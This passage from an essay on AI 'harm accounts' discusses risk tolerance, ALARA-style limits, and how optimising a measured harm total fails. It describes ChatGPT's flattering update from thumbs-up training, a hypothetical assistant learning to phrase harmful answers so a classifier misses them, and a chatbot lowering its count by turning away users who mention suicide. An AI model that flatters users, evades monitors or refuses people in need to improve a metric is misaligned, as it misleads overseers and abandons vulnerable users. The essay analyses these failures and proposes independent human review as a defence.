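Part of the answer is that a right not to be injured can't be a right to face no risk at all, because then nobody could drive past a pedestrian. Each user of the medicines assistant takes on an extra risk of 1 in 6 million and saves ten seconds, and many would agree to that if asked. The argument is much weaker for bystanders, such as a person whose medical details an agent sends to a stranger, because they gained nothing from the agent's speed.

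Radiation protection answers this more fully, because its limits work alongside justification and the duty to keep doses as low as reasonably achievable (ALARA). Under similar rules, the company couldn't remove the safety question just because it had 40 injuries to spare. It would have to show that the change did more good than harm, and keep looking for cheap ways to bring the 60 down. This deals with most of the worry about permission, but the trade remains, because the company still has to decide what preventing an injury is worth. It would have to make that decision openly, and a regulator could reject it.

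The reply fails for deliberate wrongs. A bank can plan for a few misdirected payments a year, because no system for moving money is free of mistakes, but it can't allow its agents a set number of frauds.

### When developers optimise for the total

A developer with a duty to reduce harm is under pressure to improve whatever number it reports. Kulveit and colleagues quote the AI researcher Paul Christiano, who warned in 2019 that machine learning will increase our ability to "get what we can measure". The flattering update to ChatGPT was partly an example of this. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The signal was useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to reward agreement. OpenAI believes that this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial on their own, together weakened the main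 signal that had kept flattery in check.

A harm account could fail in the same way if a developer used it for training. Suppose an assistant gives 1,000 harmful answers a day, and a classifier detects 800. The developer trains the assistant to lower the recorded number, which falls to 80. The account would show this drop whether the assistant had stopped giving 720 of the harmful answers, leaving 280, or had learned to phrase those 720 so that the classifier no longer detected them, leaving all 1,000.

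A developer can also lower the total by choosing whom to serve. A chatbot's total for self-harm would fall quickly if the chatbot turned away anyone who mentioned suicide, but the total would not include any harm that came to those people afterwards.

The usual defence is a second measurement that plays no part in training. People could read a random sample of conversations each month and count the harmful answers, and the developer would be barred from training on their verdicts. If the account had fallen by 90% and the readers' count by only 10%, most of the apparent improvement would have come from changes in wording rather than fewer harmful answers. This check works only for harms common enough to turn up in the sample.
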